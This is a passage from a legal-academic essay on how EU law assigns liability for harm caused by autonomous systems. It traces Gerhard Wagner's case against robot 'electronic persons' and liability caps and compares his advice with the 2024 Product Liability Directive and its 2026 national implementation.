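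Beckers and Teubner also criticise writers who rely on economics alone, and cite Wagner's *Robot, Inc.* as an example. They think economic analysis gives relatively little weight to matters such as compensation for victims. The criticism has some force against a theory that judges liability mainly by prevention. But on electronic persons, the economic argument and concern for victims support the same conclusion, because victims are not compensated for the €2 million of harm above the ceiling, and the incentive to prevent that harm is lost.

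The victim still has to show that the software acted wrongfully, so a court needs a standard of care for software and will face the same problems as in deciding whether a product is defective. It is also unclear why the software needs legal capacity. Beckers and Teubner think it necessary so that the user can be liable for the software's misconduct, but a statute could make users pay for their software's errors as if an employee had made them. Chesterman makes a similar point about contracts, which trading algorithms have long concluded on behalf of people and companies without being legal persons.

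### Whether software can respond to liability

Wagner's incentive argument assumes that the robot does not respond to liability, so the threat of paying has to reach a human or a company. This was a safe assumption about the self-driving cars of 2018, but it is less obvious for the AI agents of 2025 and 2026. Alexander and colleagues describe systems that can plan and act towards goals with little or no human oversight, and such a system can take costs into account. For example, if a delivery company told its routing agent that an accident costs €50,000, the agent could choose a slower street to avoid a school.

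But the agent takes the cost of accidents into account because the company included it in the instructions. Chesterman makes this point about criminal fines, which would influence an AI system only if it were programmed to maximise economic gain. A company that does not have to pay for accidents has less reason to include their cost, and one that does have to pay can include it without the agent becoming a legal person. Better planning by software therefore makes manufacturer or operator liability more effective, but does little to strengthen the case for electronic persons.

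An agent that fully understands a €3 million loss may still have only €50,000 to lose. If the risk of an accident is 1%, its own expected loss is €500, so it would not spend €15,000 on prevention if it cared only about its money. The ceiling problem therefore also applies to the agent's own incentives.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would let AI systems hold property, which would give them something to lose. An agent that earned money could build up assets or buy its own insurance, and a damages award could then affect its plans directly. This goes further than the electronic person of the 2017 resolution, whose money would have come from a fund or an insurer. The proposal would work only for systems that act to keep what they own, and only up to the value of their assets.

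Lawmakers could, however, let AI systems own property without releasing anyone else from liability. An agent could own €50,000, for example, and its manufacturer would have to pay whatever the agent could not. In the €3 million accident, the manufacturer would then owe €2.95 million. At a risk of 1%, its expected cost would be €29,500, so the €15,000 fix would still be worth making.

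## What EU lawmakers adopted, and how much they owe to Wagner

No EU institution drafted a law to make robots electronic persons. The Parliament itself had dropped the idea by the end of 2020, and the debate in Brussels was by then about which people or companies should be liable. Holding the operator liable had more support at first, and the Commission settled on the manufacturer only in 2022.

### How the electronic person disappeared

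In April 2018, the month of Wagner's talk in Münster, more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against electronic persons. They argued against three models for a robot's legal status. A robot with the legal status of a human being, they argued, would hold human rights. It could not have the status of a company, because a company needs people to represent and direct it. A trust would not work either, because it needs a human trustee.

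Wagner's objection that electronic personhood would shield manufacturers from liability is harder to answer than the open letter's objection that robots, unlike companies, have no humans behind them to act for them. Lawmakers could deal with the letter's objection by appointing someone to act for the robot.

The Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies came closer to Wagner's reasoning in its November 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*. The group wrote that, for the purposes of liability, "it is not necessary to give autonomous systems a legal personality", because existing people and organisations can be held responsible for the harm. The experts added that an electronic person would need its own funds, which would effectively cap its liability, and that victims would then try to get around the cap by suing the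 people or organisations behind the robot.

The Parliament followed in October 2020, voting 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, for a resolution on civil liability for AI. The preamble to the attached draft regulation describes AI systems as having "neither legal personality nor human conscience".

### Operator or manufacturer

The expert group wanted manufacturers to be liable for damage caused by defects, including defects that arise after sale while the manufacturer still controls the updates. It also wanted strict liability for operators of technology that runs in public places and can typically cause serious harm. It distinguished two kinds of operator. The "frontend" operator, such as a taxi firm with self-driving cars, decides how to use the system and benefits from it. The "backend" operator, often the manufacturer, keeps defining the system's features and supports it remotely. Whichever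 has more control over the risk would be strictly liable.

This would probably have given the pedestrian with the broken leg a claim against the company that runs the car's software, even if the software had no defect. The group therefore came close to Wagner on who should pay, although its use of the word "operator" obscures this. It would have held that company liable in more cases than Wagner would.

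The Parliament's draft regulation borrowed the two terms but made both kinds of operator strictly liable for high-risk systems. Operators of other AI systems would have escaped liability only by proving that they were not at fault. The draft also capped compensation under the strict regime at €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for damage to property. If an accident had injured several people and caused them €3 million in harm, they would have been left €1 million short unless they had a further claim under other rules. The Parliament had dropped the idea of electronic persons, but its draft still included the kind of liability cap that had led Wagner to oppose them.

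Wagner attacked the draft in a chapter of *Law by Algorithm* in 2021, and again the following year. He objected mainly that it targeted the party with the least control over the system. He also found a flaw in how it treated manufacturers. A manufacturer that kept supplying data and services would have been a backend operator, but the draft gave the 1985 Directive priority for backend operators. Lawyers disagreed about whether this meant that product liability merely applied first or that it excluded claims against the manufacturer under the new regulation altogether. If it excluded them, the taxi firm would have paid for every accident, and the company that wrote the software only for those caused by defects. Wagner's criticism is very persuasive on that reading. It is less so if product liability merely applied first, because both companies would then have been strictly liable.

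Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, describes a controversial discussion between the Commission's department for justice and consumers and its department for the internal market. The discussion ended with a decision to update manufacturer liability without creating new operator liability. In September 2022 the Commission published two proposals, one to replace the 1985 Directive and one for a separate AI Liability Directive.

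The second proposal would have left national rules on fault in place and made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had breached a duty of care, and the breach had probably affected what the system did, the court would have presumed that the breach caused it.

Wagner doubted that the EU needed this second directive. It covered only rules of evidence and mainly addressed the "providers" of AI systems, who are the same companies as the manufacturers in the first proposal. In 2024 he still struggled to see an urgent need for it. The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Axel Voss, the member of the Parliament responsible for both the 2020 draft and this proposal, called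 the decision a strategic mistake.

Wagner's point about overlap holds for physical injuries, which product liability covers anyway, but it is weaker for other kinds of harm. A job applicant unlawfully rejected by a hiring program, or an investor who loses money because of trading software, has no claim under product liability. The withdrawn directive would have helped them where national law already gave them a claim based on fault.

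### The 2024 Directive beside Wagner's advice

The Parliament and the Council adopted the new Product Liability Directive in October 2024. The table compares it with the advice Wagner gave between 2019 and 2022.

| Issue | Wagner's advice | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Robot as debtor | Not for now | No |
| Who pays | The manufacturer; users for fault or under existing national rules | The manufacturer; importers, platforms and others in some cases; national law still governs users |
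| Software | A product, but perhaps only standard software at first | A product, except free and open-source software from outside commercial activity |
| Defect | Required, unless proof becomes too hard | Required |
| After the sale | Manufacturer responsible for what it still controls | The same, including missing safety updates |
| Proof | Caution about easing the burden | Disclosure of evidence and several presumptions |
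| Cap on liability | Only if lawmakers debate it openly | None allowed |

The rules on control after sale make the biggest difference for autonomous systems. Wagner explains that the 1985 Directive made manufacturers liable only for defects that existed before the product reached the market. Suppose a car goes on sale in 2027, and someone discovers in 2029 that its software cannot recognise a new type of road marking. The manufacturer could fix this remotely but does nothing, and the car hits a pedestrian. Under the new rules, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that the car was safe in 2027, because it failed to supply an update needed to keep the car safe. It can still use that defence if it supplied the update and the owner refused to install it.

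Wagner supported this change, but argued that while a later update should meet the safety standard of its own time, the unchanged hardware should meet only the standard that applied when the car went on sale. Otherwise, every improvement in cameras would make older cars defective.

The Directive covers both standard and custom-made software, which goes further than Wagner suggested. He thought it might be better to begin with standard programs that companies sell like any other product, and to go on treating custom-made software as a service.

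It also goes well beyond his advice on proof. Once the pedestrian has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as sensor records and test results. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the car was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the car did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the complexity of the technology still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. This last rule resembles the presumption Wagner opposed in 2022. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

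Companies dislike these rules, as a hearing in the German parliament on 13 April 2026 showed (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung*, 2026). Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry warned that a competitor could secretly finance a lawsuit to get at a company's source code. Rupert Bellinghausen, a lawyer who defends manufacturers, thought that if an artificial hip failed in a patient who runs marathons, the maker would find it very hard to rebut the presumption that the hip was defective. Both risks depend heavily on the courts, which must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and can punish misuse of trade secrets.

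Wagner testified at the same hearing. He thought the rules on access to evidence were very good and suggested considering them for all of civil law. This fits his earlier position, because disclosure helps victims get evidence without presuming anything about a manufacturer that cooperates.

Even after ordering disclosure, a court must decide what to compare the software with. In the example of the three fleets, a court could make the third manufacturer disclose its 120 accidents a year and the cost of improving its software. But the order covers only evidence the defendant holds, and the safest fleet's record belongs to a competitor outside the case. The Directive lists a product's ability to learn among the circumstances relevant to a defect, but it doesn't specify whether courts should judge the whole fleet or a single accident. The EU also didn't adopt pure strict liability, which would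 have made the comparison unnecessary.

Wagner's own complaint about the result is that the Directive still excludes, for no good reason he can see, property that people use only for business. This has little to do with AI. If a robot mower destroys a neighbour's garden shed, the mower's maker has to pay, but if it destroys a gardening firm's equipment, the firm has to rely on national law.

### Agreement or influence

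On most of the main choices, the law ended up close to what Wagner recommended in 2019. In his 2024 article, he explains this by saying that the Directive rests on the principle that liability must follow shifts in control, and he refers to "Robot Liability" for the argument. He was interpreting a finished law, though, so his explanation shows that his theory fits the Directive but not whether the drafters got the idea from him.

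The Directive's wording gives some support to the reading that liability follows control, since how long a manufacturer remains responsible after sale depends on its control over the product. But control does not explain why an importer may have to pay for a defect in software it could never have changed. That rule exists so that the victim has someone within reach to sue.

Wagner, the expert group and the Parliament also agreed that liability should follow control. The expert group wanted the operator with more control to be liable, and the Parliament justified operator liability by the operator's control over the risk. Wagner's distinctive claim was that the manufacturer is the one in control of autonomous systems. EU institutions were not persuaded for some time after he published it. The expert group recommended strict operator liability in the same year as the chapter, and the Parliament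 did so a year later.

Dirk Staudenmayer, a Commission official, certainly knew the argument because he co-edited the book in which it appeared. He worked in the department for justice, so any influence Wagner had through him would have reached the officials who prepared the AI Liability Directive, a proposal Wagner thought unnecessary. The department for the internal market led the work on product liability.

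Wagner's own comments also make it unlikely that he played a large role. In 2022 he called the Commission's decision to reform product liability a surprise, which he probably wouldn't have done if he had helped to bring it about. Two years later he wrote that the tight schedule had left "little to no time for discussion, let alone academic input". In a footnote he allowed for two exceptions: comments by the European Law Institute, an association of European lawyers, and his own 2022 article. That article appeared after the Commission had published its proposal, so it can't have shaped the choice between manufacturer and operator.

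Others, including Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor at the University of Vienna, have a better-documented part in the drafting than Wagner. Wendehorst told the Bundestag hearing that she had been closely involved in developing the Directive at EU level. She wrote a reform draft in 2021 and 2022, then chaired the European Law Institute's working group, which submitted another. The idea of treating software as a product predates Wagner's paper, which cites a 1989 article on "intellectual products" by the British lawyer Simon Whittaker. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant had already raised the shield objection in 2017.

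Politics explains much of the rest. The von der Leyen Commission, which took office in 2019, made digital policy a priority. Revising an existing directive was simpler than harmonising operator liability, where national laws differ widely. The 1985 Directive had taken about ten years of argument with industry, but this time Wagner saw almost no resistance, even to removing the option of a cap on liability. He suspects that European industry had little reason to fight because many defendants will now be manufacturers in China and elsewhere outside the EU.

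The evidence that EU lawmakers agreed with Wagner is therefore much stronger than the evidence that he influenced them. He gave the most developed economic case for a choice the Commission later made, and may have made that choice easier to defend, but it is hard to identify a provision that would be different without his chapter. In Germany he took part directly, as a witness on the bill that puts the Directive into national law. He told the committee that the important decisions were already binding and Germany could hardly change them.

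### The law in December 2026

EU directives generally need national legislation to take effect between private parties, and the deadline for this one is 9 December 2026. The German government introduced its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), in February. It is the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, for the technology site ifun.de, that the Bundestag passed the bill in October and that it applies from 9 December to apps, cloud services and AI systems as well as physical goods.

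Austria is late in implementing the Directive. The Austrian blogger Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that the justice ministry had sent its draft to parliament only on 23 October. Consultation ended on 12 November, and by 4 December the government had still not introduced a bill. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person cannot rely directly on the Directive against a private manufacturer. Courts must interpret the old national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the injured person may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

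The new rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text applied them only after 9 December, while the 1985 Directive continued to apply only to products from before that day, so neither would have covered a car that reached the market on 9 December. A one-line correction in May 2026, the EU's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), fixed this by changing the date.

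Which law applies depends on when the individual car entered the market, not when its model did. Two identical cars with the same software and updates can therefore come under different laws. The older car's owner may benefit if a later update changes the car substantially, because the Directive treats such a change as a new entry to the market. Otherwise the 1985 rules still apply to that car. Claims under them lapse after ten years, so courts may be applying those rules to new cases until the end of 2036.

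Some lawyers already want EU law to go further. Andrea Bertolini, who wrote the 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, fears that national rules on AI liability will diverge, and proposes making a single operator strictly liable. How far this conflicts with Wagner's argument depends on who the operator is. If it is the company that supplies and maintains the system, the proposal follows Wagner in placing liability on the party that controls the system, and differs only in not requiring a defect. If it is the taxi firm, Wagner's objection to the 2020 draft applies again.

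At the Bundestag hearing, Wendehorst asked whether Germany should have used the reform to go beyond the Directive in its rules on AI, where EU law allows it. Manufacturers outside the EU have to name a representative in the EU whom victims can sue, and Wagner suggested making these representatives take out insurance. He had heard that some of them act for many manufacturers at once and have too little money to pay damages.
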